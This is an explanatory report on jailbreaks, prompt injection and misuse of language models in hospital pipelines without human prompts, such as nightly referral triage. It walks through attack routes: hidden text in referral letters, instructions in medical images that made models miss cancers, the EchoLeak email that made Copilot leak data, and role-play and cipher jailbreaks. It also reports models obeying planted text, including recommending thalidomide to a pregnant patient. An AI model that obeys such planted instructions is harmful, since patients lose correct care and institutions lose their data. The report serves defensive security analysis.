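# Jailbreaking and misuse when language models run without human prompts in hospitals and other controlled institutions

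## What it means to run a language model without human prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A human prompt is anything a person types to the model during use, such as a question in a chat product. Many institutions also run models with no place to type one. For example, a hospital can write an instruction once, have its software add it to every new clinical note, and store the answers in a database. An instruction reused in every run is a standing prompt. A pipeline without human prompts is a system in which software starts the model and supplies all its input, including a standing prompt.

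Stanford's hospitals use language models both with and without a person prompting them. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a platform that connects language models to patient records. Staff can open a chat window and ask about a patient. The hospital can also set up an "automation", which combines a fixed prompt with a fixed selection of data to do one task. According to the platform's web page (Shah Lab, *ChatEHR*), 60% of usage comes through the programming interfaces that serve automated work and 40% through the chat window.

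The security question matters most in information-controlled settings, which are institutions such as hospitals and classified networks that restrict who may read, add or export information. If nobody can type to the model, attackers lose one well-known method. How much this improves security depends on where the model's other input text comes from and how the model handles it.

### How software assembles the input

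OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes the usual input format as a list of messages, each given a role by the application. "System" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from whoever built the application, "user" messages from the person using it, and "assistant" messages from the model. "Tool" messages hold the results of tool calls, which are actions the model requests from other software, such as querying a database or sending an email. When a tool returns a result, the application adds it to the list and runs the model again. On each run, software converts the messages into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model processes them as one sequence.

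*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, represents the whole input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data: retrieved documents, tool results, web pages, messages from other models, and stored memories. In a pipeline without human prompts, s is the standing prompt and d is whatever data arrives, but u does not have to be empty. OpenAI reserves the user role for what end users send but also lets it serve as "a catch-all" for any other data an application supplies. It adds that a model running inside another company's application cannot tell whether an end user exists. The institution's software determines whether a human writes a prompt, and the model receives the same kind of sequence either way.

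Developers want some parts of that sequence to count for more than others. The *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and gives no authority to tool results, quoted text or the contents of images. Damianakis and Psounis found much the same order in several companies' documents, though they caution that it is not a standard. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction in the unquoted text of a user message carries the user's authority. If a pipeline's programmer pastes an outside letter into a user message without marking it as quoted, then on a literal reading the letter's author has the same authority as a user.

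Developers train models to respect the ranking, but no separate mechanism enforces it. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with attacks in which people took over databases by entering commands into web forms. Programmers largely ended those attacks by passing the form's contents separately from the command, so that the database engine can never execute them. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

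Experiments show how weak role labels are. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role it has assigned to each token. The researchers trained them on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that only the labels could account for any difference. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when the labels were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. That case study used one fairly small open model, but in other models too, text phrased like a user's request and labelled as tool output still registered mainly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the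 attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a test) rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

So a document in the data slot can work as an instruction if it resembles one, unless something outside the model limits what follows.

### Jailbreak, injection and misuse

Writers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Prompt Injection?* counts getting a model past its safety guidelines as prompt injection, though most security researchers would call that a jailbreak. Asking who wrote the text and who gets hurt helps to tell the two apart.

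A jailbreak is input designed to make a model produce output it was trained or instructed to refuse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) observes that the attacker is typically the user, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) adds that the victim is often unclear. Someone who extracts instructions for a crime has not harmed the system's other users. Any harm falls on third parties later, or on the person asking. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, give the medical example of a user who presents a request as fiction to obtain unsafe advice.

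In direct prompt injection, the person using a system types text that overrides its instructions. The victims are usually the institution or the people whose data it holds. In an example from Goh and colleagues, a user of a badly secured hospital system types an override and receives a list of every patient with HIV. A doctor preparing a clinic might legitimately need such a list. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) draws roughly this distinction between direct injection, which obtains something that could be proper in another context but breaks the instructions in force, and jailbreaking, which seeks something the system should never provide to anyone. A model that resists every jailbreak may therefore still be vulnerable to direct injection.

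In both cases, the writer has been given access to the system. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses this to distinguish them from indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document, record, image or message to change what the model does when it reads it. That person needs no account and may never have seen the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him, which harms both the employer and the other applicants. Goh and colleagues point out that clinical notes imported from elsewhere could similarly carry planted text into a hospital's record system.

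A persuasive injection is planted text that contains no command, only a false claim that the model relies on, such as an invented test result. A human reader might also believe the claim, so the resulting error is harder to class as a fault of the model.

In misuse, someone with proper authority over the system uses it for a harmful end, and the model follows their instructions without having to be tricked. OpenAI lists harm from simply following a user's or developer's instructions among its main risks. In a hospital, a manager could add a line to the standing prompt that moves patients whose care is expensive down a waiting list. This would harm those patients, even though the model would be running normally.

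Damianakis and Psounis note that a jailbreak is defined by the attacker's goal and an injection by the method, so a single piece of text can be both. For the same reason, a jailbreak doesn't have to be typed directly to the model.

### Four arrangements

The simplest pipeline applies one fixed prompt to a batch of documents. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at University Hospital Tübingen. Study nurses and doctors there read the notes of prostate cancer patients and copy values such as tumour stage and PSA (a blood marker) into a research database. The team gave this job to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 323 German-language notes from 100 patients, software selected the standing prompt for that stage of follow-up, ran the model five times and kept the majority answer.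 The prompt included an instruction to enter a default for any value missing from the note. Each patient had up to 61 values, and processing a note took 16 seconds on average.

About 84% of the model's entries matched the reference data. Human error accounted for some of the mismatches. An expert who rechecked the routine entries for the ten test patients found that about 7.5% needed correction. The study was a proof of concept, but Stanford runs comparable jobs every day. Shah Lab reports that one screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may qualify for inpatient hospice care.

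In an event-triggered run, the model starts when something arrives. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) studies an office assistant that starts when an email or calendar invitation comes in. An outsider who sends the email therefore chooses both the text the model reads and when it runs. The same assistant also accepts typed requests and scheduled tasks, so one installation can combine several kinds of run.

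A scheduled agent has more freedom because an agent is a model that can make a series of tool calls to carry out a task, choosing each step based on the last result. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents that wake at set intervals to check an inbox or follow up on a pending job. A system-generated prompt replaces the user's message, and the model otherwise processes the run exactly as it would a conversation. The agent can also write to a memory that later runs will read, so text that enters it on Monday may still affect a run on Friday. A background run is one that a schedule or event starts and in which no person takes part. In an attended run, a person starts the run and reads the answer.

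Finally, models can prompt one another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". In one of its examples, a chatbot passes a patient's question to a second agent with specialist medical knowledge, and so becomes that agent's user. Much simpler versions are common, such as a second model call that only puts the first call's answer into a format that a database accepts. Even then, no person wrote the second call's input, and in most cases no person read it.

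### Writing, watching and approving

People who talk about taking the human out of a system may mean the person who writes the input, the person who watches the run and can stop it, or the person who approves the output before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues arrange such roles on a single scale of autonomy, from the user as operator through approver to observer. For pipelines, it is more useful to treat the roles separately, because an institution can remove one and keep the others.

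*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Stanford that goes through the next day's operations and flags patients whose other illnesses call for a hospital physician alongside the surgeon. The team fixed the prompt before launch. Software fetches each patient's anaesthesia note and medication list, one model call classifies the case, and a second reformats the answer. No doctor types anything or follows the run as it happens. Doctors review the recommendations afterwards and are free to overrule them.

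It is harder to establish how thoroughly physicians review the cases. Physicians recorded a response in 1,077 (17%) of the 6,193 cases the tool had sorted. They may have reviewed others without recording a response, but having an approval step does not prove that they did.

A model can receive text from outsiders even when a person is at the keyboard. In ChatEHR's chat window, a clinician writes the question and reads the answer, yet Shah and colleagues found that over half of sessions drew on records from outside institutions. The personal agents that Zhang and colleagues studied can run with nobody in any of the three roles, since the owner may hear from the agent only when a preset condition is met. Between these extremes, a hospital can require approval for selected actions. Goh and colleagues suggest that a discharge assistant might draft freely but wait for a clinician's approval before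 it changes a medication list.

### The referral letters

An imaginary system that prioritizes clinic referrals can illustrate these distinctions further. Most specialist clinics accept patients only by referral, and someone has to decide who is seen first. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, a review of software for this task, describes how staff traditionally read free-text letters by hand, with results that vary from reader to reader.

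Suppose a hospital uses a language model to do the first reading of its referral letters. At two o'clock every night, a scheduler starts a program that collects the letters received since the previous night. For each letter, the program sends the model a fixed prompt, the letter and extracts from the patient's record. The model returns an urgency category and a one-sentence explanation. The program then sends all the results in a second model call, which drafts a worklist. At eight in the morning, a nurse in the booking office opens the worklist. The hospital has to decide whether she reads the letters herself or books appointments straight from the list.

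Stanford already has two automations that help sort referrals, and Shah Lab reports that one of them cut a backlog from five days to two. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) had 23 models sort 20 constructed letters into five categories, from "within a day" to "within a year". The best models agreed with a panel of four rheumatologists on 18 letters. When the rheumatologists worked separately, they were unanimous on only half. Some models rated patients as less urgent than the panel did, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The letters were ordinary, so the scores measure accuracy only when nobody is trying to deceive the model.

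No one types to the hospital's model at two in the morning. A surprising number of people can nonetheless affect what it reads:

- Patients describe their symptoms, and the referring doctor may copy their words into the letter. Some fill in questionnaires or upload documents that end up in the record.
- Outside clinics write the letters and attach reports. The hospital controls neither their staff nor their computers, and a clinic's own software may have drafted part of the text.
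- Hospital staff scan, retype and file what arrives. Their earlier notes are among the extracts that the program adds.
- Suppliers provide the model, the record system and the connections between them. Some can add text that the hospital never sees: OpenAI states that it may insert system messages, and that developers may not be aware of them.
- Administrators write or approve the standing prompt and choose which documents go in. The more detailed of the two prompts in Roberts's experiment told the models to ignore pain severity and the psychological and social effects of illness. In the hospital's pipeline, a sentence like that would apply to every patient, every night.

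Staff and administrators answer to the hospital, and suppliers do so through contracts. Patients and outside clinics do not, so what they write is untrusted text, meaning any text in the model's input that someone outside the institution's control could have written. The term does not imply suspicion of the author. It applies to an entire letter from a conscientious family doctor because the hospital cannot reliably distinguish her sentences from any that someone else inserted.

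## What removing the human prompt prevents

The strongest argument for leaving out the human prompt is that, without an input field, users cannot jailbreak the referral model, ask it for another patient's record or use it for purposes the hospital never approved. Many people can affect what the model reads, but none of them can talk to it. A patient cannot argue with it for an earlier appointment, and a clerk cannot ask it for help with a tax return.

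The closest published version of this argument is in *Prompt injection in healthcare AI* (2026) by Mat Steinlin, head of information security at the hosting company Aptible. He counts "closed pipelines with system-controlled context" among the healthcare uses with low exposure to prompt injection. Besides having no input field, such a pipeline must read only data that the institution controls, such as a curated knowledge base, so an attacker would have to break into internal systems before planting instructions there. The nightly referral pipeline does not qualify, because its letters come from outside.

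Steinlin also classes tools that only authenticated staff can use as low-exposure. A clinician who manipulates a summarising tool mostly affects their own work and has to knowingly break the rules to do it. If Steinlin is right, a hospital gains much less from removing an input field used by staff than one used by the public, though how much less depends on what the tool can access.

### Other patients' records and unrelated uses

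A hospital can keep the human prompt and still stop users from extracting other patients' records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers clinicians' typed questions. For each question, the model can access only one patient's record. During a security review in early 2026, testers tried to extract other patients' data and failed. They did get Scout to reveal more of its system instructions than Duke intended. They also found that an early version relied on the record system to decide which patients a user could see, and did not check this itself. Duke fixed both problems before the wider release.

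Scout's protection came from limiting the data, and a pipeline without human prompts may lack that limit. Although nobody has typed anything, when the referral program sends all its results in one call to draft the worklist, the model's input contains the details of many patients together.

Evidence on unrelated uses is more limited. Over 11 months, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks in Scout. Yeh and colleagues used a language model to classify each prompt by purpose, and it classified 92.5% of tasks as direct clinical care. Most of the rest were research, administration, quality checks or prompts with no clear purpose. This suggests that staff rarely used Scout for anything unrelated to their work. It is weak evidence about snooping, however, because the classification rules counted a request about a patient as clinical care unless the wording showed another purpose. A nurse who looked up her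 former husband's test results would probably have been counted as providing care. A pipeline with no input field stops her from asking the model, but she may still be able to open the record herself.

Yeh and colleagues nonetheless argue against restricting who may write prompts. In their experience, restrictions pushed staff to develop prompts in personal documents outside the hospital's oversight. They would rather let clinicians write freely, log every use and require more evidence before a prompt is used more widely. Scout's users had saved 752 prompts for reuse, two of which had completed approval for the whole health system.

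### Task, conversation and feedback

Removing the human prompt prevents an attacker from choosing the task, as they could in a chat window. The institution chooses the task in advance and can test the pipeline on it. For each of Stanford's automations, Shah and colleagues keep a set of records with clinician-checked answers and rerun the test when the underlying model changes. They could not do this for the chat window, where staff queries fell into 849 clusters of medical tasks. Prompts also varied widely at Duke, where users wrote 46,485 different ones.

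Testing a fixed task can catch errors that an individual user would miss. Clinicians at Duke testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread dose descriptions and calculated totals that were plausible but wrong. The team rewrote the prompt so that the model copied medication details word for word, and later added the same rule to Scout's system prompt so that it applied to every user. Tests like these use ordinary records, so passing them does not show that a system can withstand an attack.

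An attacker without a chat window also cannot gradually break down the model's resistance over several turns. Older results suggest this is a major limitation. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% with a single message. Goh and colleagues cite a multi-turn attack that raised the average rate at which ten models leaked their system prompts from 17.7% to 86.2%.

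But an attacker with five turns also gets five attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that when one multi-turn method beats another, it may do so only because it had a larger search budget. More recent tests suggest that long conversations add little. In *PsychJail* (2026), which tested persuasion attacks on four models, the median successful attack worked on its first turn, and the mean was below 1.4 turns for every model. *ADVERSA* (2026) covered only 15 conversations, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second, after the attacker had reframed the request.

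Feedback is probably the attacker's greater loss. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks on three recent Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. One method rewrote each request persuasively and sent it once. Another tried many rewrites, using the target's replies to decide which to pursue. A third applied fixed disguises such as encodings. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

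| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive message, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Fixed disguises, no feedback | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Against Fable 5, the guided search succeeded about 12 times as often as the single message. Against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, it did only slightly better than the single message. Removing the input field would therefore hinder an attacker a lot with Fable 5 but only a little with Fable 5.1, and a hospital could not predict this from the version number. The gap between the two methods overstates the value of feedback alone, because the guided search also sent more messages. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons within one.

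### The value of repeated tries

Removing the human prompt usually reduces the number of times an attacker can attempt a jailbreak. A person at a chat window can make 100 attempts in an afternoon and see at once when one works, while someone attempting one through a referral letter usually gets a single try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.05, that chance is 5% for one attempt, just over 50% for 14, and 99.4% for 100.

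Someone who can send many letters can still make repeated attempts. A dishonest employee at an outside clinic might send dozens without attracting attention. But the sender doesn't see the model's answers, which go into the hospital's worklist. The sender may learn of an early appointment weeks later, and ordinary clinical reasons could explain it. The lack of feedback matters less to an attacker who needs only one letter to work and doesn't care which. An attacker who guesses which model the hospital uses can also practise on a private account, although the practice will be imperfect without the hospital's standing prompt.

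The 99.4% figure assumes that tries are independent, which they rarely are. If half of all harmful requests can never succeed against a given model and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate for one try is still 5%, but an attacker who makes 100 tries at the same request has only about a 50% chance of success. If 5% of requests always worked and the rest never did, 100 tries would be no better than one. For a fixed average p, differences between requests can only make the actual chance of success lower than the formula predicts.

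Franco's data show something similar. The guided search ran for at most three steps, and the first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. If the chance of success had been equal at each step, the first would have produced only a little over a third. Requests that failed at the first step were less likely to succeed later, even with feedback. Limiting an attacker to a few tries still helps, but less than the formula implies.

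### How often typed attacks succeed

The largest numbers in medicine come from older models. *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models between August and November 2025 on eight subjects in Chinese medical ethics, including organ trading, concealing a positive HIV test and inciting minors to suicide. The models almost never gave harmful answers when asked directly. The researchers then raised each subject in three role-play scenarios of at least two turns, for 24 attempts per model and 168 in total.

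Of these, 138 produced a harmful answer, an average attack success rate of 82.1%. The rate was 38% for Claude Sonnet 4, 63% for GPT-5 and 100% for four other models. With so few attempts, a single answer changes a model's score by about four percentage points. The scoring was also strict, counting even a vague answer with a warning as a success for the attacker. Still, 72.6% of all responses contained specific, usable detail. Because every attack combined role-play with several turns, the study cannot show how much the multiple turns contributed.

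Joshi (2026), in *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries*, compared how often harmful requests succeeded in English, Spanish and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Joshi disguised 1,000 requests in each language with each of two simple ciphers, making 6,000 attempts, and human coders judged the answers. The two ciphers succeeded in 79% and 87% of attempts in Hindi, 70% and 63% in English, and 66% and 54% in Spanish. Undisguised requests succeeded less than 5% of the time in every language. Although the title refers to health-relevant queries, nearly three quarters of the requests concerned violence.

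These results come from GPT-4 in April 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Franco's fixed disguises, which included ciphers, almost never worked. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a newer cipher attack but predicts that Claude 5 models will mostly resist it, because Anthropic no longer lets developers turn off their reasoning. Better resistance to ciphers doesn't show that Hindi speakers now get the same protection as English speakers, and Franco compared models, attacks and types of harm, but not languages.

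In *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, the security vendor Mindgard, which has an interest in the result, claims that three typed prompts removed the limits on Heidi, an AI scribe that turns consultations into clinical notes. New Zealand has deployed Heidi across its emergency departments, with access for more than 1,250 clinicians. Heidi's system prompt forbade it to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. According to Mindgard, Heidi at first refused to diagnose an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman with fatigue and indigestion, but after the jailbreak it complied and also gave instructions for serious crimes. Mindgard gives no number of attempts or success rate, so the test shows at most that the attack was possible.

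The vendor's account of who might misuse the scribe is more useful than its examples of poisons and explosives. A tired doctor with a full waiting room may want a quick second opinion from a scribe that is already open, holds the patient's details and has the hospital's approval. The doctor means no harm and may not think of the request as an attack. Giving the doctor no place to type would remove this temptation, at least within the scribe.

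Typed attacks succeed less often on current models, but some still work. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a follow-up test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 harmful requests, in which four established attacks never succeeded. A new attack succeeded 38% of the time according to one automated judge and 36% according to another. The same judges scored a second version of it at 8% and 50%, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. In Franco's tests, one category included health misinformation and medical, legal and financial advice. The guided search succeeded in that category in 5.0% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 5.9% against Fable 5 and 10.9% against Fable 5.1. Neither study tested a hospital's own system.

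### From a closed route to a safer system

The 82% success rate for typed attacks measures how often an attack works once someone types it. The harm prevented by removing the human prompt also depends on how many people would try an attack and what they could obtain, so the rate does not show that removing the prompt would prevent 82% of the harm. No figure from Duke or Stanford shows how often hospital staff attempt a jailbreak.

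Many of the answers in these tests are also available elsewhere. Huang and colleagues observe that a person whom one model refuses can easily switch to a weaker one. If a hospital employee wants advice on organ trading, closing the hospital's input field mostly sends that employee to another website. The hospital gains more when the request depends on something only its own system has, such as patient records or the authority to change a booking. It also has to close the field in every tool with that access. Stanford's chat window gives staff access to many of the same records as its automations, so removing the human prompt from an automation doesn't prevent misuse of those records through the chat window.

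Jailbreak rates also do not predict how a model will treat text that arrives by other routes. Steinlin warns that a model may refuse to write harmful content and still follow an instruction hidden in a document. Safety training does not teach models to refuse actions like moving one patient up the referral list, so a model could pass every test in the previous section and still follow a hidden instruction to do so. Conversely, a model that yields easily to role-play might do no harm in a pipeline that accepts only text from a trusted database.

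Some studies of chat systems already measure an attack route that remains when the input field is removed. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations in which patients asked ordinary questions and software secretly added text to their messages. Three lightweight models recommended unsafe treatments in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 when nothing was added. In a smaller test on flagship models, the added text led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

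Although the attack took place in a chat, the harmful text came from software that the attacker controlled between the patient and the model, not from the simulated patients. Similar software could add the same text to a referral letter sent to a model that runs without a human prompt, so these figures do not show that removing the prompt would prevent the attack.

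## Instructions and false claims hidden in the data

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read, so the attack needs no input field. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a paper on attacking real applications built on language models. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), Microsoft counts the method among the most widely used in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

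### From the letter to the worklist

An attack on the nightly referral pipeline begins when someone plants text in a document. That person could be a dishonest employee at an outside clinic, a patient who uploads a document, or a criminal who has broken into the clinic's computers. The text may be in plain view or invisible to a human reader, for example because it is white on a white page or uses characters that do not print. Microsoft stresses that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

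At two in the morning, the hospital's own program extracts the text from each letter and adds it to the standing prompt. The attacker does not need to know when the program runs. Software that extracts text from a file usually ignores its colour, so the white sentence comes out like any other, while a nurse who opens the file sees nothing odd. Printing and rescanning every letter would remove white text but not a sentence in ordinary type.

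The model may then treat the planted sentence as part of the letter and sort the patient normally, mention the sentence in its explanation, or obey it. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's response depends partly on how closely the sentence resembles text from someone with authority over the model.

The model can change the worklist only through an urgency category and a one-sentence explanation, but that is enough to cause harm. If the clinic has ten urgent appointments a week and an injection moves one patient into the urgent group, someone else waits longer. An injection that lowers a patient's category is more dangerous, because someone seriously ill may wait months. The explanation also goes into the second model call along with everyone else's results, so any planted text the model copies into the explanation could affect other patients and, in systems with a memory,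 later runs.

The nurse may still catch the problem at eight in the morning if she reads the letters, because she will probably notice a visible sentence addressed to a computer. But if she books appointments straight from the worklist, she sees only a category and a plausible reason for it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats. Outsiders cannot type to it, but researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

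The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions and put confidential information in its answer, in a form that made the employee's browser send it to the attacker without a click. Anything in the model's input could leak, including earlier conversations and retrieved files. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed this email, whose instructions could pass for a message to the human recipient.

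Ravia describes this as a breach of least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the data and actions its task needs. An email from a stranger had caused the model to retrieve internal documents that the stranger could not have opened. Allowing only employees to question Copilot did not prevent this, because the model still read text written by outsiders.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said it had fully mitigated the problem without customers having to install anything. Microsoft also said that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is evidence only that such an attack was possible in a widely used product. The patch covered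 only Copilot, and Ravia warns that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted text may have similar weaknesses. Microsoft calls indirect injection an inherent risk of how current models work.

The referral pipeline is easier to attack than Copilot in one respect, because the referral program reads every letter. The EchoLeak email worked only if Copilot's search retrieved it, so the attacker had to guess what employees would ask about.

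Stealing data from the pipeline would be harder, because the model receives one patient's letter and record extracts at a time during the first stage, and its answers stay inside the hospital. Data could still leak if the worklist were a web page that loaded images from addresses the model had written, one of the routes Microsoft describes.

In *Prompt injection attacks*, Armitage (2025), a general practitioner, describes a more exposed agent that processes incoming letters, has access to patients' records, and arranges tests and appointments. He warns that a successful attack could expose a practice's entire database. The agent would need access to the whole database and a way to send data out, and a practice can restrict both.

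### Text hidden in medical images

Referrals often include images, such as a photograph of a mole or a scan from another hospital, and a model that accepts images can also read words in them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether such words could make a model miss a cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions: liver scans by CT, MRI and ultrasound, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each image, and in 594 attacks added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. A doctor then recorded whether each answer missed the lesion.

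| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate here is the increase in missed lesions, so it excludes lesions the model would have missed anyway. For Claude 3 Opus, the published rate is two points lower than that increase. Even without an attack, these models missed between a sixth and two fifths of the cancers, so no hospital should have relied on them to find tumours.

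The team placed the instruction in the text prompt, in the patient's image, or in another image that the model saw just before it. Instructions in the prompt or the patient's image were harmful in almost all cases, though less so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions in the earlier image were less effective overall. The results for instructions inside images matter most for a pipeline without human prompts, because an outside clinic can send an image but cannot normally edit the prompt.

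Hiding the words from human readers weakened the attack on some models but not others. Tiny or nearly invisible text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. With low-contrast text, the share of missed lesions fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps those two models could not read the faint words, in which case later models that can read them would be more vulnerable.

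The attacks worked on every type of image, with average success rates from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope slides. Adding a reminder about ethical standards to the prompt reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. The reminder did not help the other three models, and neither did a second model instructed to look for malicious content.

Clusmann and colleagues ran these tests between June and September 2024. They showed that a medical image can carry a prompt injection, but the rates they measured are for models that are now more than two years old.

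### Current frontier models

Developers now train models to resist planted instructions, and these attacks succeed much less often than they used to. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to test its models against direct and indirect injection. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

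| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

All three models resisted a user's override better than text planted in the data. Removing the human prompt therefore prevents a type of attack that already almost never works on these models, but not the type that works more often. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests use different attacks, and one set may be harder. The choice of model also matters, even within the same generation, since GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra on indirect attacks.

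OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so Astra's score in a test built on the same attacker may be too favorable. The security company Gray Swan provided a more independent check with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. OpenAI reports that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance over repeated attempts matters because a dishonest clinic employee could easily send 15 letters. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Astra's 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and differences between scenarios could only raise that average. The per-attempt rate is therefore at least about three times the rate in OpenAI's own test.

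Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since then, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

These numbers apply to a hospital only if it uses such a model. The Llama model the Tübingen team chose dates from 2024 and has had none of this later training. Agent tests also focus mainly on harms such as stolen data, deleted files and unauthorised payments, so they reveal little about whether planted text would make a model give bad medical advice.

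### The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark

The most detailed test of that question is the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, released in February 2026 and described in *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026). Its 9,697 items are based on medical exam questions and questions about research abstracts. Most contain no attack and test how a model handles ordinary or ambiguous questions. Another 644 have a direct attack in the user's question, and in 582 the attack is in an accompanying document, such as a false update to a treatment guideline. The attacker cannot change the system prompt.

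Each of those 582 items already includes the poisoned document, so the benchmark measures what happens once a model has read the planted text, not how likely a search system is to find it. It therefore overstates the danger for a tool like Copilot but is the right measure for the referral pipeline, which reads everything.

A judge model rates each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). An attack counts as successful if the answer scores 2 or above, where 2 is a moderate error that could mislead. A separate "clinical harm event rate" counts only answers scoring 3 or above, which could cause serious harm. Lee, Jang and Choi introduced this rate because the usual injection tests measure whether the model obeyed, which is a poor guide to a patient's safety. For example, a model may obey an order to answer in one line and still give correct advice, or politely refuse every order in a document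 but repeat the document's wrong dose. The benchmark does not measure obedience, since both rates use the same harm scale.

The main experiment tested 13 open models, each with 67 direct attacks and 64 delivered through documents. The table shows five of these models without added defences. Across the whole experiment, the judge's output was unreadable in 27% of cases, and the headline rates count all of these as serious harm. Where this affects a rate, the table gives a range from the share the judge rated harmful to the headline rate.

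| Model | Serious harm, direct attack | Serious harm, document | Moderate or serious harm, document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37–76% | 20% | 58% |
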